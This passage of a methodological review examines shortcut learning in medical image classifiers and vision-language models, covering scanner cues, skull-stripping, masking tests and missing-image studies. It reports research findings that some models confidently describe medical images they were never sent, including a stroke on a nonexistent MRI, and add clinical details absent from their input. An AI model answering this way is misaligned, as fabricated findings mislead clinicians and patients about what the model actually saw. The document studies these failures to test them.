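Some of that 54% probably reflects differences between participants more than differences between scanners. Age contributed significantly to the model that used shape maps, and the sites had recruited different kinds of participants. Site may also be harder to identify in ADNI, which has a common scanning protocol, whereas many of these sites used their own. Souza and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the information is available and did not test whether a disease classifier uses it.

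An easy precaution is to add the site and scanner model to the table-only baseline. In the two-hospital example, that baseline would also score 90%, so the network would no longer appear to gain anything from the image.

### The outline left by skull-stripping

Skull-stripping software deletes everything outside the brain, which leaves a sharp edge between tissue and black background. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers learn from that edge. They used 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 normal people, and matched the two groups on age and sex.

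They prepared the scans in eight ways. Each version showed either the whole head or the stripped brain, and did so either in ordinary grey levels or in pure black and white. For the black-and-white versions they used three brightness thresholds, set as percentages of the typical brightness of white matter. They trained a small 3D network up to 30 times on each version, using ten splits of the data and three random starting points. These are the average accuracies:

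| Image | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Black-and-white images have no contrast between grey and white matter, yet using them instead of greyscale images lowered performance on the stripped scans by at most 3.5 points. Fewer than a tenth of the paired tests showed a significant difference between the two versions. Each test set had only about 54 people, so these results don't prove that the versions perform equally well.

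To see which voxels mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the image. On the stripped scans, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the brain. The lowest threshold keeps the most tissue and so comes closest to a plain silhouette. Its heat maps were the most similar overall to those from the grey scans, with a correlation of 0.58.

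Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping induced a shortcut. I think this evidence supports a weaker claim, because the brain's outline carries real information about the disease.

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and black-and-white images still show the shrinkage, including enlarged ventricles at the middle threshold and the hippocampus at the highest. Networks trained on whole-head images at the highest threshold, which contain no skull-stripped edge, still reached 78.0%. The ten-point gain from skull-stripping the grey scans may come from the new edge or from removing the scalp and face, which a small network would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

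Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is meant to use. A silhouette is a crude but legitimate measure of brain shrinkage. It is the wrong evidence for a product that claims to detect damage to the hippocampus, and it could mislead in anyone whose brain has shrunk for another reason. The silhouette also depends on the skull-stripping software. One could measure that effect by stripping the same scans with a second program and running the trained network on the results.

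### Sex and race

Networks can also detect attributes that people can't readily see in a scan. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network to predict sex and race from brain MRI. On ADNI, the F1 scores for sex ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. For race, F1 was 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 or 0.81 for Black participants, but the test set had only 17 Black participants.

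They then tested whether an Alzheimer's classifier would use these attributes. In their baseline datasets, the training and test sets had the same mix of sex or race within each diagnosis. In the biased datasets, one group supplied most of the Alzheimer's scans for training and the other supplied most of the normal ones, and the test set reversed the pattern. A network that relied on sex as a clue would make more mistakes on the reversed test set.

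Performance dropped significantly on the sex-biased data, and recognition of Alzheimer's disease suffered more than recognition of normal scans. The drop for race was smaller. There were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance, and one of the networks may have had too few Black patients with Alzheimer's disease to learn from. The experiment shows that networks can learn these shortcuts from imbalanced training data, but the researchers created the imbalance, so it doesn't show whether a network trained on the ordinary ADNI mix learns them too.

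Achara and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in particular brain regions. They ranked the regions by their importance in heat maps from the biased classifier ($r_{\text{biased}}$), the baseline classifier ($r_{\text{base}}$) and a network that predicts sex or race ($r_{\text{group}}$), and then correlated two differences:

$$B = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{base}}, \qquad P = r_{\text{group}} - r_{\text{base}}$$

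The correlations were 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, and 0.32 and 0.08 for race. These are less impressive than they look, because both differences subtract the same baseline. If the three rankings were unrelated and each had variance $v$, then $B$ and $P$ would each have variance $2v$ and their covariance would be $v$, giving a correlation of 0.5. The researchers ran a permutation test to allow for this, and three of the six correlations passed, including, oddly, the 0.08. The falls in performance are better evidence than the regions.

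Adjusting the brightness of the scans is unlikely to remove these cues. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) split each scan into an image of its anatomy and a set of numbers describing its contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. Across three collections, balanced accuracy for predicting sex was 0.96 from either the full scan or the anatomy, and 0.78 from the contrast. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another, predictions from contrast often fell to chance, while those from anatomy usually stayed more accurate.

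The separation was imperfect. A classifier could still identify the type of scanner and protocol from the anatomy images with 42.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the main result means that designers who remove the anatomy that reveals sex could also remove evidence of the disease.

A multimodal classifier has some protection here because its table usually includes age and sex. An image branch that detects only those two will add nothing to a good table-only baseline. But if the table omits race, the image branch could beat that baseline by detecting race.

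### Hiding part of the image

Partial masking helps locate the useful evidence in an image. The tester runs the model once with only the region that should matter visible, and once with only that region hidden. If the model reads the disease, its performance should hold up in the first test and fall sharply in the second.

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, ran both tests on networks that sort brain MRI slices into three tumour types and "no tumour". The test set had 1,600 images, 400 per class, so guessing gives 25%. Asare also trained simple classifiers on features from three pretrained networks that had never been adapted to tumours:

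| Image shown | Nine fine-tuned networks | Simple classifiers on pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.2–95.9% | 91.5–93.8% |
| Brain only | 93.2–94.6% | 90.8–94.4% |
| Background only | 25.8–40.3% | 84.1–88.5% |

The first column shows how much the fine-tuned networks relied on each part of the image, because Asare masked only the test images. The networks lost 0.4 to 1.3 points without the background, and several fell almost to chance without the brain. For the second column, simple classifiers were trained separately on each kind of image, so their accuracy shows how much information it contains. They reached at least 84% accuracy from the background alone, but the fine-tuned networks made little use of it.

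A black background can predict a brain tumour because it can help identify the source of the image. One source supplied 391 of the 400 "no tumour" test images, and the tumour images came mostly from elsewhere, so anything that identifies the source helps with the diagnosis. The mask may also help, because blacking out the brain leaves a brain-shaped hole that can reveal the direction of the slice. A classifier might also recognise some test images from their backgrounds, since 36% had a near-duplicate among the images supplied for training.

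The fine-tuned networks' low scores on scans with the brain blacked out should be interpreted with some caution, because such scans are as unfamiliar to the networks as blank ones. The brain-only scores are more reliable, since any disruption from the mask would have lowered them, and they barely changed.

Even so, a model can rely on the brain region without relying on the tumour, because a source's typical brightness and sharpness extend across the whole image, including the brain. A simple classifier using the fine-tuned networks' features identified which of two sources a tumour image came from with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always choosing the more common source.

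Masking did not reveal a large difference between two of the networks. MedSigLIP-448, pretrained on medical images and text, scored 94.1% with the brain only and 25.9% with the background only. ViT-L/16, pretrained on everyday photographs, scored 94.6% and 27.4%. Asare also tested both on 1,675 images from another collection, after removing duplicates of the original data. ViT-L/16 scored 95.0% and MedSigLIP-448 scored 77.6%. Asare suggests that MedSigLIP-448 had encoded more information about the source. The source was easiest to identify from that network's features, but the explanation remains unproven.

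Heat maps were also inconclusive. Experts had outlined the tumour in 165 of the test images. With the best combination of network and heat-map method, the map's highest point fell inside the outline in 25.5% of them. Blanking only the tumour in those images would test more directly whether the model uses it.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Masking a region along its exact outline removes its contents but preserves its shape. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) therefore added rectangular masks in *Mask of Truth*. They trained separate networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays: the full image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and the last two again with a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline.

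Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. A baseline that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored between 0.60 and 0.77, and did worse than the image networks on every condition. Networks trained on full images did better when tested on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

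Some of this could be legitimate, because the heart stays visible when the exact outline of the lungs is blacked out, and fluid can collect beyond that outline. To check, the researchers asked a radiology resident to read masked images. In 35 cases where a condition was present but the lungs were hidden, the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks evidently relied mostly on information a doctor would not recognise.

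On full X-rays from another collection, the networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. That fits the idea that they relied on cues specific to one dataset, but the evidence is weak because they had never trained on full images, and even the networks trained on full images reached only 0.56 to 0.72.

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. An important sign is the size of the cup, the hollow at the disc's center, relative to the whole disc. On 1,345 photographs of the retina, the AUC was 0.68 with the full image, 0.78 with the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc removed. We would expect results like these from a network that reads the disease.

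The researchers then enlarged the visible window around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. Even the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0. A larger window was enough to push its output towards glaucoma, although disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. Comparing AUCs across masks could not have revealed this, because the cue lay inside the region that was supposed to matter, and a heat map highlighting the disc would also have looked reassuring.

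The finding applies most directly to the disc-only network, which was trained on cut-outs whose size matched the disc. This made disc size unusually easy to detect, and a network trained on whole photographs might use it less. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that depends on it could do worse for groups that are rare in its training data.

### Ageing or disease?

The hippocampus poses a similar problem because it shrinks in healthy ageing as well as in Alzheimer's disease. A network that uses only this region may be detecting the disease or estimating the patient's age, and no mask can distinguish between the two.

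Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, offers a test for this kind of case, using photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Suppose that removing age information from a network's features makes it worse at detecting glaucoma. It may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased because the patients in the dataset were older, which is a shortcut. Or glaucoma may change the optic disc in some of the same ways as ageing does, which Sharma calls an overlap. In that case, removing age also removes real evidence of the disease. The two explanations make different predictions once age no longer predicts the diagnosis:

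1. Pass each image through a frozen pretrained network to get a feature vector $x$. Train a simple classifier on these vectors to predict the disease, and record its AUC.
2. Subtract the average vector of patients under 60 from that of patients aged 60 or over. The result is the age direction. Find the sex direction in the same way.
3. Remove both directions from every vector, retrain the classifier and record the change in AUC, $\Delta$. If $u_a$ and $u_s$ are the two directions, made perpendicular and scaled to length one, the new vector is $\tilde x = x - (x\cdot u_a)\,u_a - (x\cdot u_s)\,u_s$.
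4. Pair each patient who has the disease with one of the same sex who doesn't and whose age is within two years. Repeat the first three steps on these pairs alone to get the matched change, $\Delta_M$.
5. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the matched patients, build new directions from the shuffled values and remove those instead. Average the change in AUC over 20 shuffles to get $\bar\Delta_{\text{shuffled}}$.
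6. Compute the excess, and average it over 20 random pairings:

$$E = \Delta_M - \bar\Delta_{\text{shuffled}}$$

The shuffled control is necessary because removing any two directions can reduce accuracy somewhat. If the classifier was using a shortcut, $E$ should be close to zero, since age and sex no longer help to predict the diagnosis. If there is an overlap, $E$ should stay negative.

One of the X-ray models shows why the pairs must match on sex as well as age. Removing both directions lowered its AUC for an enlarged heart by 0.023 across all patients. With pairs matched only on age, $\Delta_M$ was −0.0096 and the shuffled average was −0.0016, so $E$ was −0.0080, and negative in all 20 pairings. When Sharma also matched on sex, $E$ shrank to −0.0002. The classifier had been using sex, and matching only on age had made this look like a biological overlap.

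Sharma tested 12 combinations of model and disease and found no excess AUC loss above 0.005 after full matching. One glaucoma dataset, with only 79 pairs, was matched on age alone. The test can't reliably detect a smaller excess, because in trials with an artificial age shortcut and no overlap, one of two models showed a false excess of up to 0.005 in three of six trials. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 results.

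This conclusion is less secure for the retina. Sharma also planted a known overlap by shifting the features of diseased eyes a quarter of a standard deviation along the age direction. The drop in performance across all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the matched excess was only −0.004 because the classifier could recover much of the missing information from related features. A substantial overlap can therefore fall below the 0.005 limit. The same shift in chest X-rays gave an excess of −0.010, so the test is more sensitive there.

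A hospital that can see only a model's scores can run a simpler check by correlating the scores with age among people who don't have the disease. In the small glaucoma dataset, that correlation was 0.26 for a pretrained retinal model. Fine-tuning raised it to between 0.47 and 0.50, but the AUC, the usual measure of performance, stayed at about 0.83. This check can reveal a dependence on age, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from an overlap.

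Sharma did not test brain MRI or match patients on site or scanner. An Alzheimer's version of the test should match on both site and scanner, but this would exclude many patients where matching matters most. In the two-hospital example, pairing patients within each hospital would leave only 10 pairs at each, or 40 of the original 200 people, even before matching on age and sex.

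## Do these checks work on vision-language models that read the patient's record as text?

A vision-language model takes in text and images together through one large pretrained network, so the patient's record goes into the prompt as words (age 74, twelve years of education, MMSE 23) rather than through a separate table branch. An image encoder cuts the scan into patches and turns each one into a vector. These vectors typically join the vectors for the words in a single sequence, and the later layers mix the two.

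This means a gradient check can show little. A developer can confirm that no training signal reaches the image encoder, but the layers above it learn from the image and text together, so there is no separate image branch to isolate. People who use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, can't inspect its gradients. They can only change its inputs and compare the answers.

The table-only baseline is also harder to measure with these models. The same model's score on the record without the scan is an unreliable baseline, because the two prompts usually differ in wording as well, and the wording can affect the score more than the scan does.

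### What one phrase can do

Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, measured this on 12 open-weight models: InternVL3.5 (4B and 14B), GLM-4.1V-9B, GLM-4.6V-Flash, LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B, Ministral 3 (3B and 14B), Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 32B and 72B) and Qwen3-VL (2B and 32B). Some already have successors, such as Qwen3.5.

The patients came from two cohorts. FOR2107, a German study of mood disorders, supplied 701 people with active depression and 1,071 healthy controls. OASIS-3 supplied 487 people with cognitive decline and 849 without. Vu and Balloccu wanted scans that carry almost no information about the diagnosis, so that any gain from them would be suspicious. FOR2107 fits well because an earlier search through about four million models, using brain scans, genes and environmental risks, found none with accuracy above 62%. Vu and Balloccu say the same of OASIS-3, but the work they cite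 is about depression, and *AdaptAD* reached an AUC of 0.780 on OASIS-3, which shows that the scans in that cohort do carry information.

The first prompt contained only the patient's record. The second added a phrase saying that the model was also given "their MRI data", though it received none. The third supplied a picture of three slices through the brain, and the fourth added the volumes of brain regions in words. The last replaced the brain picture with an unrelated one, such as a photograph of a dog. These are the F1 scores for detecting depression in four of the models:

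| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.828 | 0.546 |
| Record, MRI mentioned | 0.728 | 0.480 | 0.844 | 0.281 |
| The same, with brain picture | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.846 | 0.447 |
| The same, with volumes | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.845 | 0.347 |
| Volumes and unrelated picture | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.849 | 0.365 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the phrase alone produced the entire gain of 0.57 between the first and fourth rows. Someone who compared only those two rows would wrongly attribute the gain to the scan.

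The precision and recall figures show that, with the record alone, this model classified almost everyone as healthy. It found about 58 of the 701 patients and raised no false alarms. With the phrase added, it found about 437 but raised about 62 false alarms. The evidence must already have been in the record, and the phrase made the model more likely to answer "depression". Its average probability for depression rose among the healthy controls as well as the patients. Comparing AUCs would show whether the phrase improved the ranking of patients or only moved the cut-off.

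Two more prompts tested whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. A false mention of functional MRI gave an F1 of 0.702, nearly as high as with the original phrase, while a sentence about the weather gave 0.056. Ministral-3-3B showed the same pattern, with 0.361 for the MRI sentence and 0.031 for the weather sentence. Vu and Balloccu then tried 19 short phrases and concluded that announcing that some result is available triggers the effect. The evidence for this is weak, because no phrase raised the average probability of depression among patients by more than 0.02.

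The phrase raised F1 in 10 of the 12 models on FOR2107 but in only six on OASIS-3, where the accuracy of InternVL3.5-14B fell from 85.0% to 50.5%. With the phrase, Qwen2.5-VL-32B classified nearly everyone as impaired, which still gives an F1 of 0.534.

The content of the picture made little difference to the scores. Across both cohorts, F1 was higher with the unrelated picture than with the real one in 17 of 24 comparisons. The prompt still contained some evidence from the scan, but only as cortical volumes, which leave out the hippocampus. Individual predictions can also change while F1 stays similar, so the prediction-change rate would be worth reporting.

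The explanations were no more reliable than the answers. A clinical psychologist rated 48 of them, all from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on a scale from 1 to 4. Faithfulness to the input averaged about 2.1 when the model was given only the record and 2.8 when it was also given the volumes and brain picture. Both scores are below the 3 that Vu and Balloccu treat as acceptable, because the model kept adding clinical details that were not in its input. This is only a case study, since it covers one rater and one model.

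Finally, they tried to remove this behavior by training. They built 17,202 pairs of answers from OASIS-3. In each pair, the preferred answer was correct and used only the record, while the rejected one mentioned brain imaging. After training on these pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped referring to MRI. The phrase now made little difference to its F1 on FOR2107 (0.459 with the record alone, 0.496 with the phrase), but both scores were well below its earlier 0.728.

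Vu and Balloccu describe this as a collapse towards chance, which they put at 0.52. That figure is a weighted average over both classes, whereas the models' scores cover only the depression class. For that class alone, random guesses that match the true rate of depression would score about 0.40, and always answering "depression" would score 0.57.

### Images that nobody sent

Commercial models can even describe a missing image in detail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them, without any images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. When asked about an MRI scan that didn't exist,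 Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke in the left side of the brain.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them.

This ratio makes the images look less useful than they are, because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss scores 50%, which is 71% of the score of a model that is right 70% of the time. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right on 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 52%.

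Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this. It answered 37.9% of the same questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed every commercial model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percentage points. The text of ReXVQA therefore contains enough information to earn a top score. Because Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the benchmark's own style of question, its score doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

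### Left out, blank or announced as missing

A tester can take the image away from a vision-language model in three ways, and they test different things:

| Test | What the model receives | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | A prompt that implies an image, but no image | Whether it detects the gap, and what it answers if it doesn't |
| Blank image | The same prompt with a uniform picture | Whether it recognises an unusable image |
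| Announced absence | A prompt stating that the image is missing | What it can work out from the text when told to |

The first test, a silent omission of the scan, also happens by accident when software fails to attach one. Vu and Balloccu's prompts that mention an MRI without supplying it are silent omissions too. Their record-only prompt is a separate case because nothing in it suggests that a scan exists.

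Scores also depend on whether the model is told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they left out the images without saying so. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that the model reasons differently when it assumes an image is there. Any change of wording may also move the score, since they compared only one phrasing on one model. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image will miss some of them.

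Testing with a blank image can give a more reassuring result than leaving the image out. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* tested nine commercial models with a grey picture and a question about a lesion. None reported a lesion, and each asked for a better image. But those models were newer than the ones in *Mirage*, and their instructions allowed them to do so, while the benchmark prompts in *Mirage* mostly demanded exactly one answer. A fair comparison would run all three tests on one model, with the same instructions and the same freedom to refuse.

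### How a question gives away its answer

The text-only model's success on ReXVQA raises the question of what it had learned to use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such clues in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical image benchmarks. They screened for these, among others:

- a correct option that is longer or more specific than the rest
- wrong options made implausible by words such as "always", "never" or "only"
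- a correct option that alone names a location, direction or range
- options that don't fit the grammar of the question
- words that the question shares with one option
- labels, arrows or medical devices visible in the image

Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full input, 54.0% without the images and 29.7% with the answer options alone. To test whether clues in the options caused this, Wang and colleagues rewrote options while keeping the image, question and correct answer the same. Making the options similar in length lowered accuracy by 6.6 points across 306 questions. Removing absolute words lowered it by 3.5 points and removing clues about location or range by 4.8, each across 101 questions.

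After the length edits, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that length had been influencing their choices. If the rewritten questions had simply been harder, mistakes should have spread over all the wrong options.

A patient's record can contain similar clues even when there are no multiple-choice options. If it lists donepezil, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for Alzheimer's disease, a model can predict that diagnosis with little use of the scan.

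Both groups also built cleaner benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. This discards many sound questions, because even when the text gives no clue to the answer, at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions.

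The remaining questions are also unusual because their text suggests a wrong answer. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. Wang and colleagues report a text-only accuracy of 5.2% on their 1,000 selected questions, and the selection probably explains much of that low score too. A cleaned benchmark is useful for comparing models, but the gap between its text-only and full scores overstates how much images contribute in general.

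### Removing only the lesion

A model can recognise that a grey square is useless and still answer from context when it receives a real picture of a bowel or a breast. The lesion-erasure study was designed to detect this. It tested nine commercial models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are much newer than the models in the other studies here, though GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer still.

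The researchers took 219 medical images with a marked lesion and used software to fill in the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they filled in a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion alone. The question stayed the same. Their main measure is

$$\mathrm{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "denied" means that the model answered that the lesion was absent or referred the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that denies a lesion whenever it detects editing. Gemini 4 Argon denied 58.9% of erased lesions and about 11.9% of intact ones in the control images, for an ESG of 0.470. That was the best of the nine, and the lowest was 0.269.

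All nine models therefore used the lesion to some extent. They were right on 83–89% of the images that contained a lesion, but they still reported one in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been removed. On unedited images without a lesion, they reported one 9.0% to 30.9% of the time, so the rate on edited images is not an estimate of false alarms in a clinic.

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, each reading images from their own field, still saw the lesion in 16 of the 36 images it had been erased from. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the lesion 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%), so leftover traces can't fully explain these reports.

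Training on edited images improved the test result more than it fixed the underlying problem. After such training, the researchers' own small model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each with one polyp frame and one polyp-free frame from the same patient, it told the two apart no better than the model it was trained from.

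Erasing a lesion from the image works when a mask can enclose it. Alzheimer's disease shrinks tissue across the brain, so there is no single region to erase. The closest equivalent is to keep the prompt word for word and replace the scan with one from a patient with a different diagnosis.

### Where the image helps

Skin complaints give the image more of a chance, because patients struggle to describe what they see. Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *IMCBench*, simulated online consultations in which one model played the patient and another gave advice. Each patient had a real photograph of a skin condition and an invented medical record. Two models then scored the safety of the advice from 1 to 5, mainly on whether it firmly sent people who needed a doctor to see one. The researchers ran 150 consultations per model in each setting, and these are the falls in the safety score,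 with 95% intervals:

| Model | Without the photograph | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.49) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.38) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.35) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.40) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Nova 2 Lite Think | 0.07 (−0.11 to 0.26) | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.57) |
| Average | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.32) |

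On average, the photograph provides a real but small benefit, and only two of the four models have intervals that exclude zero. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

The design probably understates the photograph's value. Without it, the simulated patient still described the lesion's colour, shape and size, so the fall measures only what a picture adds to a description. The scoring also didn't penalise advice to see a doctor about a harmless condition, so a model with no photograph could stay safe by sending everyone to a doctor. The results also need caution because the two scoring models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were among those tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

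A second example involves difficult diagnoses. In *MedReaMM*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 625 published case reports, averaging 2.79 images each, and asked 23 models for ten possible diagnoses per case. Three medical students screened the cases for text or images that gave the diagnosis away, and two senior doctors then removed cases that were inaccurate or lacked enough information to support the diagnosis. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the main diagnosis in 68.0% of cases. Google has since released Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

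For a subset of the models, the researchers compared seven combinations of inputs: the record alone, the images alone, the record with captions, the images with captions, the record with images, all three together, and all three with captions from other patients. The captions gave only basic facts, such as the type of scan and the part of the body. All three inputs together worked best in every model they compared, so the images added something that neither the record nor the captions supplied.

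Captions from other patients made the results worse than having no captions. This shows that the models use the captions, but not whether they also use the images, because a wrong caption could mislead a model either way. Comparing the captioned record with and without the images is more informative, because the captions stay the same.
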